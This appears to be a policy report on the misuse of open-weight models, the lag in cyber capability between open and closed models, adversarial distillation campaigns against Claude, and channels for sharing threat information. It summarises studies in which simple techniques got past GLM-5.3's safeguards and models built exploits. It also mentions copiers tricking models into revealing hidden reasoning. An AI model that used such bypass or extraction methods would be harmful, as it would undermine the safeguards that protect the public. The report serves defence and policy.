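In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

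Researchers outside Anthropic also met little resistance. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000 in computing, though the group spent more than $100,000 in total, including preparation. No provider's safeguards intervened, including those of Z.ai, whose own service could have filtered the requests. A provider might reasonably have taken the work for legitimate testing. Still, an attacker who can get this much help from the published model has little reason to remove its refusals.

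Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave similar results when AISI tested it in July with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. The two institutes had switched off the outer safeguards of the US closed models to measure the models' full ability, so the results compare what the models can do, not how well each company protects them.

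### How far behind the open models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight model roughly measures how much capability a blocked attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model and how long defenders have to prepare.

AISI estimates the lag by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. It gives each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which range in difficulty from those suited to a technically trained beginner to those suited to an expert. It also has the models attack simulated company networks. Taking over one network of about 20 machines requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

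Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also thinks its method slightly underrates open models, since it didn't tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

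Other estimates use different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares hacking skill and overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability.

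| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Several | About 4.4 months |
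| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | About 6 months |

A single figure for the lag can therefore mislead, because the lag depends on both the ability and the day. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag is shortest on the day of a release, which is often when people quote it. Raschka also counts only public models, so developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

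Models released a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. In spring 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. In July Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-building tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, the best models could run any code they chose on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

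The closed models did not keep that advantage for long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer open model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new and better-protected networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI judges that the lag has stayed roughly the same since July. Defenders who used the spring's closed models to find and repair flaws therefore had a useful head start, but many organisations take longer than that to replace old software.

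Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress about a steeper fall. He testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by 4 to 6, partly because of adversarial distillation. He compared countries, so his figures aren't a direct check on AISI's. His organisation also represents the companies whose lead is shrinking.

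### What blocking still achieves

Blocking attackers can prevent a good deal of harm even if most of them move to another model. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 20% chance of success with a closed model, so about 20 succeed. If the company blocks them all and 60 move to a model that gives them a 10% chance, about 6 succeed. If the second model is as good as the first, about 12 do.

Criminologists often find that when crime is blocked in one place, only some of it moves elsewhere. A burglar stopped by a new lock may not know another street well enough to work there. Misuse of AI probably moves more easily, since changing models can take minutes and the new one may accept the same request. But a safeguard that some attackers get round may still stop others, so a company shouldn't dismiss it for that reason alone.

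Attackers who need the newest abilities seem to lose some capability by moving away from the strongest closed models. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that those models kept a clear advantage in long operations, where a model has to work reliably and recover from setbacks, though the gap may be shrinking on some of these tasks. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the most capable closed models. Epoch AI's researchers spent about $100,000 trying to break into the Chrome browser with GLM-5.3 and failed, although Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

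A tool that works once in ten tries may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give him a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, but AISI's simulation has no defenders. Money is unlikely to stop him either. AISI calculated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also got less far. An attacker forced to switch models can therefore end up spending less, even if his attacks take longer and fail more often.

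Attackers' behaviour also suggests that they value closed models. The Chinese user who wanted to discredit Takaichi described having DeepSeek and Qwen available but still turned to ChatGPT. The Russian group in Latin America disguised its location to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in Russia. The operator who was building password-stealing tools kept using ChatGPT after refusals and changed his requests. A company that refuses a request and watches what the user does next gets another chance to recognise him if he tries again, but it has to weigh this against the help he may get before it closes his account.

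### What a company's own records leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they find, but these reports can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and acknowledges that they aren't typical. Apart from one instance of copying, none of the cases involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Limited access and stronger filters may have kept attackers away from these models, but attackers may also have escaped notice or found a cheaper model sufficient.

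The details of a case often come from the attackers themselves. When OpenAI described a romance scam run from Cambodia, its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't confirm either figure. A scammer or a government employee writing to a superior has reason to exaggerate. For the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI could compare the user's status report with public posts. It found the posts, but they had hardly any audience, and none of the memes on Pixiv had more than 108 views.

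A developer can't tell from its own case count whether misuse has fallen overall. Between early 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, according to Scripps News. The number of new cases can rise because attackers become more active or OpenAI gets better at catching them, and it can fall because attackers give up or move to a company that watches less closely. A developer that sees less misuse after tightening its filters has improved its own service, but it can't tell how much of the harm has moved elsewhere.

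Suppose Anthropic bans 100 accounts for phishing, and the next month OpenAI finds 30 new accounts doing similar work. Any number of the 30 may belong to people Anthropic banned. The two companies can find out only by comparing details such as payment records, network addresses or the wording of requests. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI is "only one part" of the world of AI and welcomes the threat reports of Google and Anthropic. Public reports can reveal a match, as they did for the actor that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disrupted, but they often come late. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes activity that the company had stopped as early as December 2025.

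Even if all closed providers pooled their records, they would learn only how many banned users reappeared at another closed provider. A user who disappeared from the pooled records might have given up or might be running GLM-5.3 on their own machine.

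## Detecting and stopping large-scale copying of models

A company that wants to copy a model's abilities needs thousands or millions of good answers from it, while an extortionist may need only one. This kind of copying, called adversarial distillation, therefore leaves more traces than most misuse, and a developer can find and ban many of the accounts involved. But the developer can't follow a copier who spreads the work over several companies' services, or easily tell how much the copier has gained.

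### What a copier gains

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a collection that includes much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate very good solutions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving difficult problems. CNAS explains that another company's model can help in both phases.

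A company that wants its model to get better at translating old banking software into a modern programming language can have Claude invent and solve thousands of such tasks as training data. It can try to obtain Claude's step-by-step reasoning along with the finished code, so that its own model learns the method. It can use Claude to remove duplicates and subtle errors from data it already has. It can also ask Claude to grade its own model's attempts and use the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning. Only a very capable model can do this grading, because it involves judging whether a translated program still does everything the original did.

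"Copying" is a loose word for some of this, because the student model picks up some of the teacher's skills but doesn't become a replica. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the student traditionally learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all its possible outputs. Today's copiers mostly use ordinary answers, and when they have Claude grade answers, the grades may contain hardly any of Claude's own text.

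The gains from copying can build on each other. A model that has learned from better examples solves more problems in reinforcement learning, and its developer can use those solutions to pre-train the next model. If the developer publishes the weights, other companies can learn from the improved model too. The copying company also saves computing power, because the original model's developer runs the machines that produce the data.

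### The campaigns that developers have reported

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each reported copying in February 2026. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, but did not name a culprit. OpenAI named DeepSeek. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes OpenAI's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that generated training data, cleaned it and tuned the copier's model towards preferred answers.

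Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. It reported three campaigns in February and a fourth in a letter to US senators on 10 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*; eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). It gave newer figures for Alibaba in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

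| Anthropic's report | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | (included above) |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | (included above) |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

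The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the September report's total at almost 200 million exchanges over five campaigns. That is about twelve times the February total, but some of the increase may come from better detection.

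DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and to write versions of politically sensitive replies that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot focused on coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

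In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They said Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

### How a developer recognises copying

Since single requests look harmless, Anthropic looks for patterns. It becomes suspicious when many requests concentrate on a few abilities, repeat the same structure and ask for material that is valuable for training. It also looks for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times, which suggested that one operator was dividing the work among them. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their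 full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than their price would suggest.

Copiers can make each account look ordinary by spreading their traffic over more accounts. In the spring campaign, Alibaba's alleged operators averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. In the summer, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the roughly 3,500 accounts in the September report produced that peak, each sent about 800 a day, which is much easier to notice. To collect the summer's 151 million exchanges at the spring's slower pace, the operators would have needed more than 60,000 accounts. Watching for heavy use can't stop the copying, but it forces the copier to obtain and manage many more accounts.

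Resellers supply accounts in those numbers. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copier's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Even a good filter will flag many honest customers, because copiers are rare. Suppose copiers control 1,000 of a developer's million accounts. A filter that catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 copiers' accounts and almost 10,000 honest ones. If the developer acts only on accounts that a second, independent filter of the same quality also flags, it will catch 810 copiers' accounts and about 100 honest ones. The second filter could use another company's records. Two filters that use the same developer's records are less likely to be independent, since an unusual but honest business might trigger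 both.

Copiers can also avoid the filters by buying conversations that other people have had with Claude. According to Uren, resellers in China sell records of their customers' requests and Claude's answers to companies that train models. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, likewise lists harvested user exchanges among the methods in Anthropic's September report. If a reseller's customer is a student asking for help with her code, her request is genuine, so no filter could find the copier's purpose in it. The developer could still notice that she was using a reseller's account, but it wouldn't learn who bought the record afterwards.

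### Who is behind the accounts

A developer can close an account for breaking the rules without knowing who runs it. If the developer wants to sue or wants a government to impose sanctions, it needs a name and stronger evidence.

Anthropic says it identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence from network addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. These links don't by themselves prove that either company's management ordered the copying. For MiniMax, Anthropic could also compare the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans, which are useful evidence because they come from outside Anthropic's own systems.

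In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors behave the same way on their services. Anthropic doesn't identify those cases or say whether the other companies' data ever changed its conclusion. OpenAI's separate accusation against DeepSeek adds some support, because two developers with different records named the same company. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the logs behind them, so outsiders can't check how much the confirmations added.

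One company's records may not be enough to detect a copying campaign. CNAS gives the example of a copier who could query GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at the same time, so that each company would see only part of the campaign. The US agencies describe copiers whose software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks the one in use.

In the dispute over Kimi K3, the accusation came before the evidence. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model with outputs from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

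The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and US export controls kept it off the market from 12 June until the end of the month. Moonshot would therefore have had only a few weeks of access before Kratsios made his accusation. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests a few weeks might be enough to collect material for the last stages of training, but Fable 5 is unlikely to be the source of most of Kimi K3's ability.

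The agencies' September document repeats the claim about Kimi K3, and some of its other claims have dates that don't fit. It describes DeepSeek collecting material from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. It also connects the material to DeepSeek's R1, which was already public by early 2025. The agencies may have confused R1 with a later version. The models they say Moonshot copied include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors are a good reason to ask for the underlying evidence before imposing penalties, though they don't clear either company.

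Neither Moonshot nor any of the other accused companies appears to have replied publicly in detail. Their training data could largely settle the matter, but outsiders can't inspect it.

### What the defences cost honest users

Anthropic has tightened identity checks for student accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers most often created fraudulent accounts through those routes. Students, researchers and start-ups tend to have little money and few formal records, so they may find the checks hardest to pass. Professional resellers have more practice at passing them. Uren reports that they forge identity documents and, when a forgery isn't enough, send agents to low-income countries to recruit real people who complete the checks in person. According to CNAS, one reseller lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses. Stricter checks raise that cost,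 but they may also turn away honest applicants with unusual papers while failing to stop resellers.

Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. They usually do this by hiding the model's full reasoning, but that makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached a conclusion, and copiers still sometimes trick models into revealing the reasoning. Anthropic said in February that it was developing further measures to reduce the training value of Claude's answers without making them worse for legitimate customers.

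The US agencies recommend that developers go further and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers. This is the riskiest defence for honest users, because they wouldn't know their answers had been altered. In the example of a million accounts, the single filter would send altered answers to almost 10,000 honest customers. One of them might be a programmer at a hospital who receives slightly faulty code and installs it. If the developer had openly refused her request, she could have complained or used another model.

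Copiers may also be better than honest customers at noticing altered answers. The agencies report that copiers test the quality of answers to detect such defences. A developer should therefore alter answers only when several independent signs point to copying, and should never alter code or advice in a way that could cause harm if the suspicion is wrong. Blocking the account is safer, though the copier then knows it needs a new one.

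All these measures work better if several developers adopt them, but developers have been slow to plan a joint response, partly because of competition law.

### How much copying contributes

Copying may have had a large effect on the US lead, which Meserole said had fallen from between 12 and 18 months to between 4 and 6. He gave these figures in reply to a question at the June hearing, and they do not appear in his *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). In the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he says that a market for copying emerged while the lead was shrinking, and that he doesn't think the two are "unrelated". This is an expert's opinion, and he didn't estimate how many of the lost months were due to copying. Chinese developers have also smuggled in chips, rented computing power abroad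 and done their own research, any of which could have narrowed the gap.

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the best Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and that repeated copying explains this better than independent work does. But the gap would also have stayed constant if Chinese companies had started later and then improved at the same speed as American ones.

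CNAS argues more broadly that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into copying if it weren't worthwhile. It quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation clearly improved models' scores on particular tests.

This evidence makes it likely that copying helps, but it doesn't show that copying is decisive, because a company will buy training data whenever the data costs less than the alternatives. Uren reports that Chinese users buy access to Claude at discounts of as much as 70% to 90% off the official price, so even a small benefit could justify the purchase. Some of the companies' use of Claude isn't distillation. The US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude's programming tool for its own software development,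 which saves engineers' time but doesn't in itself train a model.

The amount of data also suggests a large effect. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the February campaigns extracted 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning. CNAS concludes that the extracted data would far exceed R1's even if the three companies divided it. An equal third would be between 8 and 21 times as large. But DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it extracted roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

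Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar point. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet it makes some of China's strongest models. He suggests that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been closer to common industry practice. Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and that xAI had done so to some extent with OpenAI's.

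His argument has the same weakness as the argument from volume, because both rely on what Anthropic detected on its own service. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, whose models the US agencies also list among its sources, or through accounts that Anthropic never found. Even a small number of exchanges can be valuable if the model is grading difficult work in them. Anthropic's count alone can't show whether DeepSeek depended heavily on copying, so pooled records would help settle the dispute as well as improve detection.

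*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports government action but acknowledges the disagreement. It notes that a teacher model's outputs don't always improve the student, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader weakens the second doubt, though nobody outside the company knows how well the grading worked. The White House called the copying industrial in scale but accepted that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

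A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are more realistic. Sokhansanj wants the US government's testing centre, CAISI, to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether existing open-weight models already help attackers as much. CNAS also favours controlled experiments, though it thinks the case for action is already strong enough.

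For now, copying probably saves Chinese developers time and money, especially in coding and reasoning, but nobody has shown whether it saves them weeks or many months. Sokhansanj opposes new property rights in model outputs but, like CNAS and IAPS, supports sharing information about fraudulent accounts. Sharing this information takes fairly few resources and is worthwhile even if copying contributes little. Severe sanctions are harder to justify without a better estimate of how much copying helps.

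### Whether developers are only defending their profits

AI developers trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). Sokhansanj adds that developers have also benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. He warns that if developers may learn from everyone else but can stop others from learning from their models, a few companies will gain even more power.

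This is a good argument against letting developers own whatever their models produce. It also gives governments a reason to ask who benefits from a proposed penalty. But it doesn't excuse forged identities, and it has little bearing on the danger to the public. Anthropic's past use of pirated books doesn't make patients any safer if a copied model helps criminals attack hospitals. The safety argument, however, depends on the copy having dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, so developers who make it should publish tests of copied models.

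### Whether anyone can stop the trade

Uren doubts that the United States can defeat the market that supplies the copiers. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China all pay resellers for access to American models. The resellers sell records for training as a by-product, so they would stay in business even if no company wanted to copy Claude. Uren expects them to adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban. He writes that the export controls on Fable 5 probably did prevent copying for a few weeks, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the model. He sees more promise in penalties against particular companies, such as Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York, but he doubts that the US government would risk damaging its relations with China.

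He argues convincingly that the market will survive, but defenders can still make copying slower and less useful. A company that buys records of other people's conversations can't choose prompts that target the skills its model lacks, or have Claude grade its model's latest work. Detection that pushes copiers to rely on such records therefore takes away some of the most valuable help, even if the accounts keep coming back. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on hacking skill, so even a one-month delay would give defenders noticeably more time to repair their software.

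## Setting up a channel for sharing threat information

Two developers that have banned the same phishing group can find this out only by comparing records. Before they do, they have to agree on who may take part, how much customer data to share, and what a company must do when it receives a warning. Sharing too little information won't catch anyone, but careless sharing can leak attack methods or get an innocent customer cut off from every major AI service at once.

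### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" to mean three activities that need separate rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings and warnings in which each participant gives and receives. In incident reporting, a company notifies a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. In incident response, the affected company's own technical, legal and security staff lead the effort to contain the damage and recover from it, often under great time pressure.

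Suppose a developer discovers that a certain way of wording requests gets past its biology filter. Warning other developers is sharing. If somebody has already used the trick to get help with a weapon, telling the regulator is reporting. Blocking the trick and finding out who used it count as response.

The Forum warns against letting participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. It has an interest in this, since its members would bear such duties, but the concern is realistic. A company lawyer who fears that every early warning could lead to an investigation will advise staff to stay silent. The protection should cover only the warning, though, and telling rivals first shouldn't exempt a company from regulatory scrutiny of a serious incident.

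In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Frontier Model Forum states that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The Forum also points out that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the staff to act on the reports, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the company already knows the cause.

### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation, in which the members' experts and lawyers defined the scope and arranged legal protections. The Forum had first tried simply notifying researchers at other member firms about OpenAI's threat reports and about jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

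The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about the attackers, their methods and the indicators that identify them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously.

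The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the members' specialists would receive information they could use. Much ordinary misuse probably falls outside it, including the romance scam that OpenAI found in Cambodia. The extortionist who wants to use a model to break into a hospital is a harder case, because the published definition of a threat concerns attacks on models themselves. If he used a new jailbreak, members could share it, but it is unclear from the public wording whether they could also share his account details.

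The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, safety testing, better safeguards and safety research, all restricted to safety and security purposes. For example, a member that learns how good a rival's model is at writing malware may build a test for that ability, but may not use the information to plan a competing product. The Forum has not explained how it would detect a breach. The published terms also don't require members to act on a warning.

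In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could serve an honest or a harmful purpose. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on that expansion in May.

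The channel may since have expanded to cover the copying of models. In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Tech Brew's summary of that report, *AI's biggest rivals unite against China*, describes the sharing as a plan, so it is unclear how much data the three had exchanged by then. According to the summary, the companies also wanted assurance that the sharing wouldn't bring antitrust action.

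Outsiders can't judge how well the channel works. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper from November 2025, found "very few public details" about how members share information, and the Frontier Model Forum has added little since. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the channel with concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't say what the improvements were, how many warnings members shared, how quickly the warnings arrived, or how many were wrong. Its *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from 31 July 2026, lists no later report on results.

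Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could learn from the details, but yearly totals would reveal very little. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, writes that his company, Trinity Cyber, gives several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security firms. That figure shows that people use the channel, but not that the indicators are useful. The Forum could go further and publish how many warnings led to a match and how many of those matches were mistaken.

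### One warning from start to finish

The Forum doesn't publish the route a warning takes, so the following example is invented. It involves two developers, Alder and Birch.

On Monday, Alder's monitoring system links 40 new accounts to one another. They pay with cards from the same small issuer, connect through the same few ranges of network addresses, and ask in nearly identical words for copies of hospital login pages. An analyst reads some of the conversations, concludes that a phishing group runs the accounts, and closes them.

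She then prepares a warning. Sending Birch the full records would be easiest, but they contain names, card details and private conversations, and one of the 40 customers may be innocent. So she puts the email addresses and card numbers through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same address always produces the same string, so Birch can hash its own customers' addresses and look for matches without receiving the address of anyone who isn't already its customer.

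Hashing gives people limited protection. Although it is hard to calculate an address from its hash, anyone can guess addresses and check whether the hashes match. The older, still common type of network address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. Alder and Birch can prevent outsiders from doing this by mixing a shared secret key into the calculation. Because both companies have the key, each could still guess the other's addresses, so they also need a rule against it or a more elaborate cryptographic method that reveals only the entries both companies hold.

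Hashing also finds only exact matches. If the group changes one letter of a prompt, the hash changes completely. The analyst instead sends a short description of the wording, along with the network ranges. This partial information matches more of the group's accounts, but also more accounts belonging to honest users.

She sends all this as a structured record that Birch's computers can read. Cybersecurity companies already have a common format for describing threats (STIX) and a method for transmitting it (TAXII). In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend extending such standards to attacks on AI systems rather than inventing new ones. The record also states how confident Alder is, who may see the warning, and when it expires. The warning needs an expiry date because a network address that a criminal uses today may belong to somebody else next month.

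On Tuesday, Birch checks the network ranges against 100,000 recently active accounts, 50 of which belong to the group. The check flags 45 of the 50, but it also flags about 1,000 honest accounts, or 1% of them, because the ranges belong to a service that many people use to hide their location. Only about 4% of the flagged accounts are the group's. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 174 hours, or more than four working weeks, and the group would have moved on by then.

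Birch therefore reviews only the flagged accounts that also match the description of the wording. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 40 of the group's accounts and 10 honest ones remain. The reviewer can read those in about a day.

She bases her decision on what each account has done at Birch, because Alder could be wrong. One of the ten honest accounts belongs to a firm that runs phishing drills for hospitals and can show her the contract. She clears all ten, closes the 40, and tells Alder on Wednesday which indicators worked. Alder may then discover that it banned the same firm, and reverse the ban. Without Birch's reply, Alder would keep sharing network ranges that flag more than 20 honest customers for every attacker.

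### How fast to warn and who may pass it on

Indicators lose their value at different speeds. Copiers and resellers adapt within a day, so companies have to share warnings about accounts within hours. A report of a jailbreak stays useful until each company has fixed the weakness behind it. A finding about a dangerous capability may matter for months, which leaves time to check it carefully. Gekker and colleagues recommend putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, which makes sense for warnings about accounts as long as the sender can correct them later.

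Security teams often use traffic-light labels to show how far a warning may be shared. Red is for named recipients only, amber for the recipient's organisation and sometimes its clients, and green for the wider professional community. Alder could mark the hashed account details amber and a general description of the fake login pages green. Birch could then forward the description to hospitals, which need it most, without sharing any customer data.

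The receiver's duties can be modest. Birch should check each warning within an agreed time, have a person review a match before any ban, report the result and delete the data when it expires. An obligation to ban every matching account would do harm, because all members would then repeat any one member's mistakes.

### Three designs

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which firms exchange warnings about threats. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked better information sharing the second most important priority for AI security. The paper suggests a dedicated ISAC for AI and finds that the Forum's channel lacks sufficient breadth of participation, depth on security and structured day-to-day sharing.

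Banerjee and Aarne (2026) offer a more detailed plan in *AI Integrity*. They want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC with five developers, four cloud operators and four national security agencies. Companies would contribute incident reports, new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The agencies would contribute information that no company can gather alone, such as which government is behind an attack and which software flaws its hackers are exploiting.

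The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for an AI ISAC. The wording quoted by Banerjee and Aarne concerns sharing across critical infrastructure sectors, although Tech Brew describes the ISAC as a centre for fighting distillation. Banerjee and Aarne criticise the plan for leaving out the companies that develop frontier models. AI is not one of the US government's 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). Designation would give AI companies real-time threat intelligence from the government, often free of charge.

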